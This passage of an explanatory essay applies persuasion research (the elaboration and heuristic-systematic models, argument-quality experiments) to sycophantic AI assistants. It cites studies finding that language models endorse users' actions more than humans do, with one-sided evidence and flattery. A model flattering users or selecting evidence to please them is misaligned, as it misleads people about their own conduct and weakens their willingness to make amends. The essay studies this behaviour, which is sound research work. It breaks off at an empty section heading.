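# Do AI assistants that agree with users persuade through their arguments or through surface cues?

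## Agreement, judgment and the two routes to persuasion

Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted. Early research treated it mainly as a problem of accuracy, as when a user claims that Nice is the capital of France and the assistant agrees. Later researchers turned to personal advice, where no one can look up who is right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared advice from people with replies from 11 language models (the systems on which assistants run) and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In their experiments, participants who received an agreeing reply about a quarrel felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends than those who received a disagreeing one.

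That result does not show what in the reply persuaded the user. The user may have found the reasons convincing, liked the praise, or assumed that a machine would be impartial. Social psychologists have studied the same question in speeches and advertisements since the 1970s, and their theories distinguish persuasion through scrutiny of arguments from persuasion through simple cues. The distinction matters to developers because a less friendly assistant that gave the same reasons and facts would mislead users less if they respond mainly to a friendly manner, but about as much as before if they respond to the reasons and facts.

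### The parts of an agreeing reply

A man and his wife learn that she is six weeks pregnant. They spend Christmas at his brother's house, where he quietly tells his parents. His brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. When his own wife doesn't drink and gets sick, his siblings become suspicious, so he tells them too and asks them to keep it secret. The brother tells his wife, who cries for the rest of Christmas. The man asks whether he was in the wrong.

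The story comes from a Reddit forum where people submit their quarrels for judgment, and the top comment sided against him. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, took his side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) print GPT-4o's reply next to an opposing one that follows the human commenter's arguments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the preprint of the same research. The agreeing reply opens with "You're not in the wrong." It then says that sharing such news is natural, that the man was trying to be considerate about his sister-in-law's loss, and that emotions are unpredictable. It ends by telling him not to feel guilty.

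Six parts of this reply could each affect him.

| Part | What the term covers | In the reply about the pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The position taken on the user's view or action | He was not in the wrong |
| Supporting reasons | The arguments and facts given for the verdict | Sharing joyful news is natural; he was as cautious as he could be; emotions are hard to predict |
| Omitted considerations | Relevant points against the user that do not appear | Six weeks is early; he was a guest in his sister-in-law's home; he could have waited |
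| Validation | Approval of the user as a person, or of the user's feelings and insight | He was "thoughtful" and should not feel guilty |
| Tone | How the reply sounds, apart from what it asserts | Neutral and fairly formal |
| Source | Who or what the user believes the adviser to be | An AI system |

Omitted considerations are the hardest part of a reply to notice because nothing in the text marks them. Here they become visible only when the agreeing reply is compared with the opposing one, which emphasises the timing and the setting. The agreeing reply mentions the miscarriage, but as proof of the man's tact. Even if each of its statements were defensible, the selection would still favour him. This is called one-sided evidence, meaning facts selected because they favour the user's view, with contrary facts left out. The pregnancy case is fairly typical, since Cheng and colleagues found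 that agreeing replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective.

The source of agreement matters partly because of what people assume about machines. Most people know that a friend who takes their side may just be loyal, but participants in the same experiments often described the agreeing assistant as "objective" or "fair".

In practice, tone, praise, verdict and reasons are hard to separate. Calling the man thoughtful both praises him and gives a reason for acquitting him. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the voice of a close friend while keeping the content the same. In the friendly version, he is "definitely" not in the wrong and his conduct shows "a lot of empathy", so the change of tone also strengthened the verdict and added some praise. In the friendly version of the opposing reply, the criticism is weaker. His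 timing is "a bit insensitive", where the neutral wording charged him with a lack of consideration. This is a problem for anyone, including developers, who wants to change one part without changing the others. A style-level mitigation changes tone, praise or other presentation while keeping the verdict and evidence the same, and a content-level mitigation changes the verdict, the reasons or the balance of evidence.

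### Thinking as a matter of degree

By the late 1970s, persuasion research had produced conflicting results. Expert speakers sometimes persuaded better than inexpert ones, sometimes no better, and sometimes worse. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) proposed in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that such results depend on how much the audience is thinking. Their model concerns attitudes, which they define as general evaluations of people (including oneself), objects and issues, so it covers a man's judgment of his own behaviour at Christmas.

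Petty and Cacioppo use the word "elaboration" for careful thinking about the merits of a message. Someone who elaborates compares an argument with what they already know and draws their own conclusions. Elaboration ranges from no thought at all to a full examination of every argument. Their example is a tax reform proposed by the US Treasury Secretary. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new system. Another backs the plan because the Secretary seems credible, or rejects it because any tax increase is unacceptable. Nobody could examine every message they receive in a day as thoroughly as the first citizen examines this one.

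How much a person thinks about a message depends on both motivation and ability, and a shortage of either is enough to limit that thinking. People are more motivated when the issue affects them, when they are responsible for the judgment, and when they have a high need for cognition, a measured tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. Ability depends on things like prior knowledge, an understandable message and freedom from distraction.

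When motivation and ability are both high, people take the central route: they scrutinise the arguments, and their attitude depends on the balance of favourable and unfavourable thoughts they have while doing so. Argument quality has the most influence on this route. Psychologists define strong arguments as those that produce mostly favourable thoughts in people who think about them carefully. When motivation or ability is low, argument quality matters less, and people may be persuaded through the peripheral route, by a cue. A cue is a feature, such as a likeable or expert source, that can change a judgment without any assessment of the arguments. If the message offers no usable cue either, the person keeps the old attitude.

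Petty and Cacioppo compare the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. The prepared student relates each question to what he knows of the subject. The unprepared student may read every question just as closely and remember it afterwards, but he picks answers using rules such as "a is seldom correct". Attention to the text is therefore a poor sign of elaboration. A user can read an assistant's reply twice without testing any of its claims against what happened.

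The prepared student may also get the answer wrong, because thinking on the central route isn't always rational. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective elaboration, in which a person accepts whatever conclusion the arguments support, from biased elaboration, in which something makes the person's thoughts favor one side. A couple comparing mortgages wants the best loan and has little stake in which bank offers it. Parents deciding whether their children are delinquents find one of the answers threatening, so their thinking is more likely to be biased. A man asking whether he spoiled his sister-in-law's Christmas seems much more like the parents than the couple, because he also has a stake in the answer.

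Petty and Cacioppo predict that, for the same message and the same amount of initial change, attitudes resulting mostly from thinking about the arguments will last longer, guide behaviour better and resist attack better than attitudes resulting mostly from cues. They explain that a person weighing arguments draws on the relevant knowledge repeatedly, which ties it together and makes it easier to retrieve, whereas a cue may require drawing on it only once. They add that people who sense they have thought hard about something may trust the result more. They also allow that cues can produce durable attitudes if people meet them often enough, which is why advertisers repeat themselves. An assistant that a person consults every day could provide that repetition.

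This suggests that the man in the quarrel will think carefully about the advice, because he cares about the answer and knows the events better than any adviser could. If so, much of the influence should come from the supporting reasons and relatively little from the friendly manner. That prediction is less certain, though, because his knowledge favors his own side and he hopes for a particular answer.

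### Cues and arguments at the same time

Shelly Chaiken independently developed a similar division, starting with her doctoral research in the 1970s. In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) call the effortful mode systematic processing. In the other mode, heuristic processing, people apply learned rules of thumb such as "experts know best", "consensus implies correctness" or "argument length equals argument strength".

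In Chaiken's first experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or disparaged undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a change such as a move to trimesters. Some students expected to discuss the same issue at a later session, and they responded to the arguments regardless of how likeable the administrator was. The others expected to discuss a different issue, so they had little reason to think about this one. They moved towards the view of the likeable administrator, who had praised undergraduates, and the arguments did not affect them.

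So far the two theories largely agree. Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model goes further in letting both modes run at once, and in specifying how they combine. Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran tested this with an invented answering machine, the XT-100. Participants read a favourable description that came either from *Consumer Reports*, a credible source, or from a Kmart promotional pamphlet, and the arguments in it were strong, weak or mixed. Among participants who thought their opinion would count, three patterns appeared:

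- Where source and arguments pointed in opposite directions, the arguments alone determined attitudes.
- Where they pointed the same way, each made its own contribution.
- Where the arguments were mixed, the source coloured what participants thought about the product, and also affected their attitudes directly.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood, who support a rival model, contrast this with the elaboration likelihood model, which they say treats the two routes as mutually exclusive. Petty and Cacioppo actually describe a continuum with a tradeoff, in which cues become "relatively less important" as scrutiny increases, but they do not say that cues stop mattering. The two models do disagree, but less than the word "exclusive" suggests.

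For assistants that agree with users, the relevant case is the one where the arguments and surface cues all favour the same conclusion. In the pregnancy reply, the verdict, the reasons and the praise all support the man's view, as does the assistant's apparent expertise if he takes it for an expert. A thoughtful reader may respond to both the arguments and the cues, so a rise in the man's confidence could reflect almost any mix of the two. The only way to tell how much each contributes is to vary them separately.

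Chaiken's model also describes when people stop thinking about a judgment. They want a certain degree of confidence in it, called the sufficiency threshold, and prefer to reach it with little effort. They use rules of thumb first, and move on to systematic processing only if they are able to and are still less confident than they want to be. Later versions add that people do not always want accuracy. They may want to defend a position they already hold, or to get along with someone, and either motive makes their thinking selective, usually without their noticing.

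Roger Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken studied the defensive motive using a campus issue in which students had a personal interest. Students rated an opinion poll as more reliable when its result suited them. When they also had arguments to read, an unfavorable poll seemed to make them less confident, so they turned to the arguments and read them selectively. A favorable poll appeared to make them confident enough to base their attitudes directly on their interests.

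This complicates the prediction about the quarrel. High personal stakes gave the man a reason to think hard. But if "You're not in the wrong" makes him as confident as he wanted to be, he can stop at the first line, and the reasons below it hardly matter. He would read a reply that went against him more closely. Whether users in his position stop early or keep reading is an empirical question, and the answer may well depend on whether they are anxious to learn the truth or came for backing.

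### One feature, several roles

"Central" and "peripheral" describe what a person does with a feature of a reply, and the same feature can work differently on different people. Both theories therefore count against classing reasons and facts as always central, and warmth, praise and source as always peripheral. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. To an older smoker worried about tar, the list may contain real arguments. To a teenage smoker who cares about image, the scenery is the relevant information. A teenager who doesn't smoke may be briefly impressed by the number of reasons, whatever they are.

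Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, list five things that any feature of a persuasive situation can do. It can serve as a cue, change how much a person thinks, bias that thinking, change how confident the person is in their thoughts, or count as evidence. Their examples concern mood, expertise and attractiveness, but warmth in an assistant could plausibly do all five.

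Suppose the man is tired and reads the friendly version of the reply on his phone. He accepts the verdict because he likes the voice, so the warmth has served as a cue. On another evening he might be willing to think a little, but a cheerful and trustworthy-sounding opening could reduce how much he does. Happy people often scrutinise messages less than sad people do, and readers examine a message more carefully when they doubt the honesty of its source. If he is already thinking hard, warmth can bias his thoughts, because a good mood can bring agreeable ones to mind more readily. He may remember the considerate things he did that day before the careless ones.

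Timing affects the fourth role. Petty, Briñol and Jamie Barden made participants happy or sad after they had read a message, and found that the happy ones relied more on the thoughts they had already had about it. This held for people inclined to think, while for the others happiness acted only as a cue. A few kind words at the end of a reply might therefore make the man more confident in his reasoning without changing it.

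Warmth can also be evidence. An attractive face is relevant to judging a beauty product, and an adviser's warm manner is relevant to deciding whether to confide in them again. Warmth might even bear on the quarrel, because a human stranger who stayed friendly after hearing the story would be giving a small sign that the behaviour was not outrageous. Software that is friendly to everyone gives hardly any such sign, though a user may still take its friendliness for one.

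Parts of a reply that look like pure content can also persuade by either route. Adding a weak reason makes a message less persuasive to people who are thinking carefully, but it can make the message more persuasive to people who are not thinking much, because they may just count the reasons. A long reply with many weak justifications could therefore persuade by its length. Similarly, the assistant's verdict can persuade people who apply the rule that consensus implies correctness, or people who think carefully and weigh it as the opinion of an adviser with a good record.

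Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) went further and argued that persuasion follows a single route. On their view, people draw conclusions from both cues and arguments as evidence, and the two differ in matters such as how easy they are to use, not in kind. The present question largely remains even if they are right, because researchers would still have to find out whether users respond to the reasons in a reply or to its manner.

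This flexibility is also a weakness, because if any feature can play any role, a theorist can explain almost any result after the fact. *The elaboration likelihood model*, a later review and critique, raises the model's descriptive nature as a major issue. The theory is useful only when researchers separately establish how much people were thinking, most often by comparing their responses to strong and weak arguments.

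### What a study can measure

"The assistant persuaded him" may refer to several different changes. His position is whether he thinks he was wrong to tell his siblings. Extremity is how far his attitude is from the midpoint of the scale, and certainty is how sure he is of it. Extremity and certainty can vary separately, since a person may be quite sure of a moderate view or unsure of an extreme one. Cheng and colleagues' main measure is felt rightness, a rating from 1 to 7 of how right or wrong one's own behaviour was. It gives some information about position and extremity but does not measure certainty directly.

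Intentions concern what he will do next. The researchers asked participants whether they should apologise, do something to improve the situation, and change something about themselves so that it would not happen again, and averaged the answers into a measure of willingness to repair. Reliance concerns how much he will depend on the assistant in future. Studies often approximate this by asking whether he would use it again for similar questions. Ratings of the assistant cover the quality of its reply, its competence, its honesty and its goodwill.

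The ratings measure appeal, meaning how much users like and trust an assistant. Influence is how far the assistant changes their judgments or intentions. Intending to come back is an intention, but it counts as appeal because it concerns the assistant rather than the quarrel. Appeal and influence often rise together, so it is easy to mistake one for a sign of the other, but appeal can rise without influence. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants who believed that a person had written the reply rated the adviser higher, but the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer who tracks satisfaction scores is measuring appeal and may learn little about influence.

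Agreeing replies seldom reverse users' opinions, because they argue for positions the users already hold. The classic persuasion experiment, by contrast, presents people with a case for something they do not yet believe, and counts success as movement across the rating scale. Users who receive an agreeing reply can become more extreme or more certain, but those who began at 7 out of 7 can change only in certainty. Petty and Cacioppo cite older work in which people grew more confident of an attitude when they learned that others shared it, and felt a sense of "rightness" when they held the same opinions as other people.

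In some cases, sycophancy may change a user's opinion rather than reinforce it. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that he did what was right for him, the reply contradicts his stated opinion but protects his self-image. Cheng and colleagues count this as sycophancy too, and it could well persuade him. Undecided users can also end up taking a side.

A gap between two groups also doesn't establish that anyone changed sides. Participants in the first vignette experiment were imagining themselves in a stranger's quarrel, so they had no settled view of their own to overturn. Their average felt rightness was below the midpoint after opposing replies and above it after agreeing ones, but without a neutral reply for comparison, the gap could owe as much to the opposing reply as to the agreeing one. To see what agreement does to an existing opinion, a researcher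 needs to know where the person stood beforehand and to ask about certainty as well as position. The man would probably give the same answer to a yes-or-no question before and after, even if he had gone from wondering whether to apologise to being sure that he need not.

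## How strong and weak arguments reveal which route is at work

People seldom state the rules of thumb they rely on, so a researcher learns little by asking what persuaded them. Psychologists instead test this indirectly, by giving some readers good reasons for a conclusion and others poor reasons for the same conclusion. If the good reasons persuade more, the readers must have thought about them. If good and poor reasons persuade equally well, the readers were probably responding to something else, such as who was speaking or how much was said.

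### Building the test

Many of the classic experiments use the same proposal, which students tend to dislike. It would require final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Researchers begin by writing a large pool of arguments for the exam. One is that, in a five-year study, average grades at Duke University rose by 31% after it introduced the exam, compared with 8% at similar universities without it. Another is that a friend of the author had to take such an exam and now has a prestigious academic job.

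A separate group of people then reads the arguments in a pretest. The researchers ask them to think about each argument and write down whatever comes to mind, a procedure called thought listing. The readers or outside judges mark each thought as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. Arguments that mostly draw favourable thoughts go into the strong set, and those that mostly draw counterarguments go into the weak set. The researchers check that the two sets are about equally long and equally easy to follow.

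New participants take part in the main experiment. Each of them gets strong or weak arguments, with or without a cue, in a situation that gives them much or little reason to think. Every combination occurs, which makes eight groups. From their attitudes afterwards the researchers can calculate two differences:

- Argument gap = average attitude after strong arguments − average attitude after weak arguments
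- Cue gap = average attitude with the cue − average attitude without it

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that the argument gap grows as people think more, while the cue gap shrinks. Statisticians call each pattern an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe points out in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* (1995) that neither gap has to reach zero.

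### An exam next year or in ten years

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this with 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students believed they were rating the broadcast quality of taped policy statements. They all heard the same speaker give eight arguments for the exam, but half heard strong arguments and half heard weak ones. Half were told that the statement came from a commission on higher education chaired by a Princeton professor, and half that it came from a class at a local high school. To vary motivation, the researchers told some students that the exam might be introduced the following year and others that it would be introduced in ten years, when it could no longer affect them.

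The table shows each group's average attitude as a standard score. Zero is the overall average, and higher scores mean more support for the exam.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, non-expert source | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, non-expert source | −0.58 | −0.64 |

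Among students who might have to sit the exam, the argument gap was about 1.1 and the source gap about 0.1. Among students the exam could not affect, the argument gap was only about 0.3 and the source gap was about 0.7. Both interactions were statistically significant, though the source interaction only just reached significance. With about 18 students in each group, the experiment alone is fairly weak evidence for a general theory.

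A control group of eighteen students, who heard no message, averaged −0.18. Only two groups differed reliably from them, and both had heard strong arguments about an exam next year. When the exam was ten years away, the professor's commission was more persuasive than the high-school class, but the researchers could not show that either had changed students' views. Part of the difference may have come from students turning against the exam after hearing weak arguments from the high-school class.

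Petty and colleagues also asked the students to write down the arguments they remembered. Students recalled more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones (4.2 versus 3.2). But those facing the exam recalled no more than the others, and recall was almost unrelated to agreement.

The pattern also appears when the cue is a celebrity endorsement. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes a 1983 experiment in which Petty, Cacioppo and David Schumann showed participants a magazine advertisement for an invented product, endorsed by either a celebrity or an ordinary person. Participants who expected to choose such a product in the near future responded to the quality of the claims, while the others responded mainly to the celebrity.

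### Counting reasons and weighing them

Petty and colleagues gave every student eight arguments because people can notice that a message contains many arguments without considering any of them. This casts doubt on Chaiken's trimester experiment, which compared two arguments with six. The same doubt applies to a second experiment by Chaiken (1980), in which less involved students were more persuaded by one argument from a likeable person than by five from an unlikeable one, while involved students leaned slightly the other way. The involved students may have thought the five arguments through, or simply been impressed that there were five.

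In a 1984 paper, *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, Petty and Cacioppo varied the number and quality of arguments independently. Students read three or nine arguments for the exam, all strong or all weak, and the exam either might affect them or would not. Students with nothing at stake agreed more after reading nine arguments than three, even when the arguments were weak. For students with something at stake, reading nine instead of three increased agreement if the arguments were strong and reduced it if they were weak. This suggests that students evaluated the arguments when the exam might affect them and otherwise relied on how many there were.

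A longer list of arguments is not always more persuasive. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a 1987 experiment, again compared nine arguments with three. It created high involvement by letting students vote on the questions in their own final exam. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, and their number made no significant overall difference.

Prior knowledge also affects whether people use such a cue. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) write that people who could recall little about a topic relied more on external cues, while those who could recall more used what they knew to criticise the message. People who lack the knowledge to check a message may instead use the rule that length implies strength.

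Users of language models are often in that position. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models with explanations of different lengths, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although the answers were no more accurate. People seem to have applied the length rule. But the longer explanations may also have contained more statements that seemed convincing to someone who did not know the subject, in which case people were evaluating the content and misjudging it. The 1984 design could distinguish between these two possibilities. If researchers padded the explanations with poor reasons, people who were judging by length would become more confident, and people who were evaluating the reasons would become less confident.

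The finding is also limited to trust in a factual answer, so it doesn't show whether a long reply makes people surer of an opinion they already held. The man who announced the pregnancy at Christmas knows what happened because he was there, so he has less need to judge a reply by its length, though he may not want to check it.

### The same test on an agreeing reply

Suppose researchers recruit many people in this man's position, who initially rate the rightness of what they did at 4.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person then gets a reply that opens with "You're not in the wrong" and gives either three strong reasons or three weak ones. The strong reasons are that he told his siblings only after they became suspicious, that he asked them to keep the news secret, and that his brother was the one who passed it on. The weak reasons are that Christmas is a happy time, that people generally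 like babies, and that somebody once announced a pregnancy at a wedding and nobody minded. Half of the replies also praise him as thoughtful. Half of the people read their reply in a quiet room, and the rest read it while following a television programme.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the ratings to expect after the reply if the elaboration likelihood model is right and praise works as a simple cue.

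| Reply | Attentive users (invented) | Distracted users (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reasons, praise | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Strong reasons, no praise | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Weak reasons, praise | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Weak reasons, no praise | 4.4 | 4.8 |

The argument gap is 1.4 for attentive users and 0.2 for distracted ones, while the praise gap is 0.1 and 0.6, respectively. Yet the average rating rises from 4.5 to roughly 5.2 in both groups. A study that only compared ratings before and after the reply would find the same influence on everyone, without showing that it came from different parts of the reply. Removing the praise would help distracted users considerably but attentive users hardly at all.

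Even without praise, distracted users who read weak reasons end up at 4.8, above their starting point. They might be following the verdict, or they might be impressed that the reply gave three reasons, whatever their quality. Every reply contains both a verdict and reasons, so this design cannot separate the two explanations without another group who saw only the verdict.

In the table, distraction makes the strong reasons less persuasive and the weak reasons more persuasive. Real experiments have produced this pattern too. Simply Psychology explains that a distraction can keep people from having the favourable thoughts a strong message would prompt, but also from arguing silently against a weak one. A busy user of an assistant is therefore less protected against poor reasons than an attentive one.

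The table is based on the assumption that praise is a cue, so praise adds the same amount to strong and weak reasons. If praise instead made users think less, it would narrow the gap between strong and weak reasons, and if it made them more confident in their own thoughts, it would widen the gap. Pablo Briñol and Petty demonstrated the second effect in 2003 by having participants nod or shake their heads while listening to a message about campus identity cards, supposedly to test the headphones. Nodding increased listeners' confidence in whatever they were thinking, so it made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, whereas a simple cue would have made both more persuasive.

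More careful thinking and greater confidence in one's thoughts would both widen the gap, so attitude ratings alone can't show which is responsible. Lists of people's thoughts can help, because thinking harder should change the thoughts they list, whereas greater confidence should only make them trust the same thoughts more.

Some features of style make some people think more about a message and others think less. Petty and colleagues mention a study in which rhetorical questions led uninvolved listeners to think more but disrupted the thinking of involved ones. An assistant that asks "Who wouldn't want to share news like that?" sounds friendly, but the question may also change how much the user thinks about the assistant's argument.

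### What makes an argument strong

Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis pooled 134 effects from earlier studies and broadly confirmed the prediction that argument quality matters more when people think more. Simply Psychology, which reports this result, also notes that most of the classic evidence comes from students in brief laboratory sessions. Critics believe the experiments share a weakness in how they define a strong argument, and pooling the results would not remove it.

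Researchers classify arguments as strong when they produce favourable thoughts in a pretest, so it is unsurprising that these arguments persuade people who think about them. O'Keefe made this objection in a 1990 book, quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), where he compared the finding to "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." He added that a failed experiment could not count against the theory either, because if strong arguments did no better than weak ones among people who should have been thinking, researchers would conclude that they had chosen the wrong arguments or failed to make people think.

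A related complaint is that nobody knows what the strong arguments have in common. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, divided argument quality into strength, which is how probable it seems that the proposal will have a given consequence, and valence, which is how desirable that consequence is. When they had people rate the original exam arguments, the consequences in the strong and weak sets differed in desirability but not in probability. Students may have preferred the strong message because they wanted the higher starting salaries it described and not the extra anxiety before exams described in the weak one.

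The method is circular, but only in part. The pretest establishes how people respond when a researcher tells them to think. The experiment found that students responded the same way without being told to, that they did so more when the exam was next year than when it was ten years away, and that the source mattered more when the exam was ten years away. The pretest did not guarantee these findings, and they are what make the method useful. To learn whether users are weighing an assistant's reasons, a researcher needs two sets of reasons that draw different responses from people who weigh them, but does not need to explain why the responses differ.

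Having independent evidence of how much people were thinking matters more. If a researcher infers from the argument gap that people were thinking, and then uses that thinking to explain the gap, the reasoning is circular. In the 1981 experiment, the researchers set the exam date in advance, so they could predict which students should show the larger gap.

Some evidence also suggests that the original strong arguments are better by an independent standard. In *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, two judges assessed nine strong and nine weak arguments using a list of critical questions, such as whether an effect might have another explanation. Their answers counted against the weak arguments about 25% of the time and against the strong ones about 3%. The weak arguments did worse on both probability and desirability, so Areni and Lutz's participants had apparently overlooked real flaws.

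The same researchers then tested whether such flaws matter to readers. They gave 60 students at the University of Nijmegen a text about introducing an oral graduation exam, either at their own university the following year or at Leiden in about ten years. The strong and weak versions of the text listed the same three benefits, but the weak version supported them badly. It cited a rise in grades after another university introduced the exam, but included the fact that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. It also relied on a teacher's word that the exam had improved teachers.

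The flaws made no detectable difference to attitudes, even among students who would have to sit the exam. With only 15 readers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The thought lists are more informative, because only two of the 302 thoughts students wrote down concerned the flaws. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken later varied desirability and probability separately in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, and found that texts promising more desirable consequences were more persuasive.

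An agreeing assistant gives reasons for a conclusion that the user would like to be true, and any faults are likely to be in the support for that conclusion, which is where the Nijmegen students failed to look. A large argument gap would therefore show that users responded to the reasons, but not that they had checked them. A small gap could mean that users ignored the reasons, or that they thought about them at length without noticing what was wrong with the weak ones.

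### When the cue is a short argument

Kruglanski and Thompson, whose unimodel treats cues and arguments as evidence that people use in the same way, criticize these experiments for a different reason. The arguments usually take several paragraphs, while the cue is a line about who is speaking. If people who are not trying hard use whatever is easiest to take in, they will follow the source and ignore the arguments even if there is only one route. Kruglanski and Thompson say that the pattern can be reversed by presenting information about an expert as a résumé several pages long, which then influences mainly the people who are thinking hard. They also argue that experimenters tended to choose cues that were less relevant to the issue than the arguments, and that cues and arguments tend to have similar effects once their length, difficulty and relevance are equal.

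Some figures from the 1981 experiment fit this criticism. Students rated how qualified the author was on a scale from 1 to 11. Describing the author as a commission led by a Princeton professor, rather than as a high-school class, raised the rating by 1.1 points. Giving strong arguments instead of weak ones raised it by 2.7. Students were judging the author's expertise more by the arguments than by the description, so the experiment compared a large difference in arguments with a rather small difference in source.

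Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model reply, fairly, that any feature can play several roles, so sources were never peripheral by definition. Both sides now expect a long résumé to matter most to people who read it carefully, but they still disagree about whether persuasion has two routes or one.

Developers don't need to settle that dispute, but they do need to take the point about length seriously. In an agreeing reply, praise is often a few words near the top, and the reasons fill the paragraph below. If distracted users respond mostly to the praise, that may be because it is short and comes first. A one-line reason in the same place, such as "you asked them to keep it secret", might influence them just as much. An experiment that compares praise with reasons should therefore match them for length and position, so that developers can separate the effect of flattery from the effect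 of layout.

### Running it on assistants

Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels cannot be used to measure an argument gap, because the agreeing and opposing replies differed in their verdict as well as their reasons. To measure one, researchers would have to change only the reasons and keep the verdict, the number of reasons, the length and the tone the same.

Software can help with some of that matching. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores English text on 15 dimensions of persuasive language, including evidence, politeness and emotion, and suggests using it to check experimental materials. For example, two replies meant to differ only in their reasons should get similar politeness scores. The tool cannot do the pretest, because it detects signs of argument, such as statistics and connecting words, but does not judge whether a claim is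 true or an inference valid.

Researchers need to choose people for the pretest more carefully than in the exam studies. Those students were reading a case against their own interests, so they had good reason to find fault with it. An agreeing reply defends the user, and O'Keefe notes that people ordinarily have favourable thoughts about a position they already lean towards. Told that Christmas is a happy time, the man may think of how pleased his parents looked, and then remember that he did ask everyone to keep quiet. These thoughts turn a weak reason into a decent one. Weak reasons could then persuade him almost as well as strong ones, however hard he thinks, and a researcher who looked only at the difference between their effects would wrongly conclude that he had hardly thought at all.

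Researchers could guard against this by pretesting the reasons on people who already take the man's side, and using as weak arguments only those that even these people find unconvincing. They could also ask users in the main experiment to list their thoughts. The lists should contain little about the quarrel if users were following a cue, but many details the assistant never mentioned if they were building their own defence.

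## How agreement can strengthen a view the user already holds

Unlike the speeches in the exam experiments, an agreeing reply supports a view the user already holds. It may make the user more confident, stop them from looking for more information, or make their view slightly more extreme. Several processes could cause these effects, and they produce different results in experiments.

### Less scrutiny of welcome conclusions

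In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez asked volunteers to judge a student's intelligence from a stack of cards containing unflattering information about him. The volunteers turned over one card at a time and could stop once they had reached a conclusion. According to Decision Science News, those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going, hoping to find something nice to say.

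In a medical version from the same paper, students tested their own saliva with a paper strip for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had invented. The strip never changed colour. Students who believed this meant they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result and repeated the test more often than those who believed it meant they were healthy. Users of an AI assistant can similarly add context and ask again when they dislike its answer, and stop when they like it.

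In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), 54 students read short arguments for and against seven proposals, such as abolishing the death penalty, and rated how well each conclusion followed from its premise, whether or not they believed it. On five of the seven issues, students with firm views spent longer reading the argument against their position and rated it about half as strong as the argument in favor. When students later listed their thoughts about a conclusion, those who disagreed with it raised more objections. The other two issues showed no reliable difference.

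Edwards and Smith attribute this to how people search their memory. Any argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches for material to undermine it, which takes time. Readers skip this search when the argument fits their beliefs. A rival explanation is that people know more arguments for their own side. That would also make their thoughts one-sided, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would spend longer on unwelcome arguments or list more thoughts about them.

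On this account, people check an argument less carefully when they welcome its conclusion, but they don't give it extra weight. Reduced scrutiny therefore can't by itself make the man who announced the pregnancy at Christmas surer, though it can let weak reasons influence him. He may accept that emotions are hard to predict without asking what that has to do with telling his siblings. In an experiment, the strength of a reason should matter less when it supports his view than when it opposes it. He should also read supporting reasons faster and object to them less. Some of this asymmetry is reasonable, because a person with good evidence for a belief can expect an argument against it to contain a mistake.

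People sometimes examine messages they agree with closely. In Jason Clark and Duane Wegener's 2013 discrepancy motives model, people who meet an opposing message want to defend their attitude, while people who meet an agreeing one may want to strengthen theirs, especially if it feels shaky. In experiments with Leandre Fabrigar, Clark and Wegener found that people with mixed feelings about an issue examined messages they agreed with more closely than messages they disagreed with. In related experiments, people also examined an agreeing message more carefully when its source lacked expertise, perhaps because they worried that the source would argue their side badly.

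Many people who ask whether they were in the wrong presumably have mixed feelings, so they may read "You're not in the wrong" with some care and find weak reasons disappointing. A user who is already convinced and regards the assistant as expert and objective has less reason to check. If a study includes both kinds of user and reports only the average, it could partly hide the difference between them. Researchers would need to measure how torn users are before they read the reply, then test whether strong reasons have a larger advantage over weak ones among torn users than among convinced ones.

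### Agreement as a second opinion

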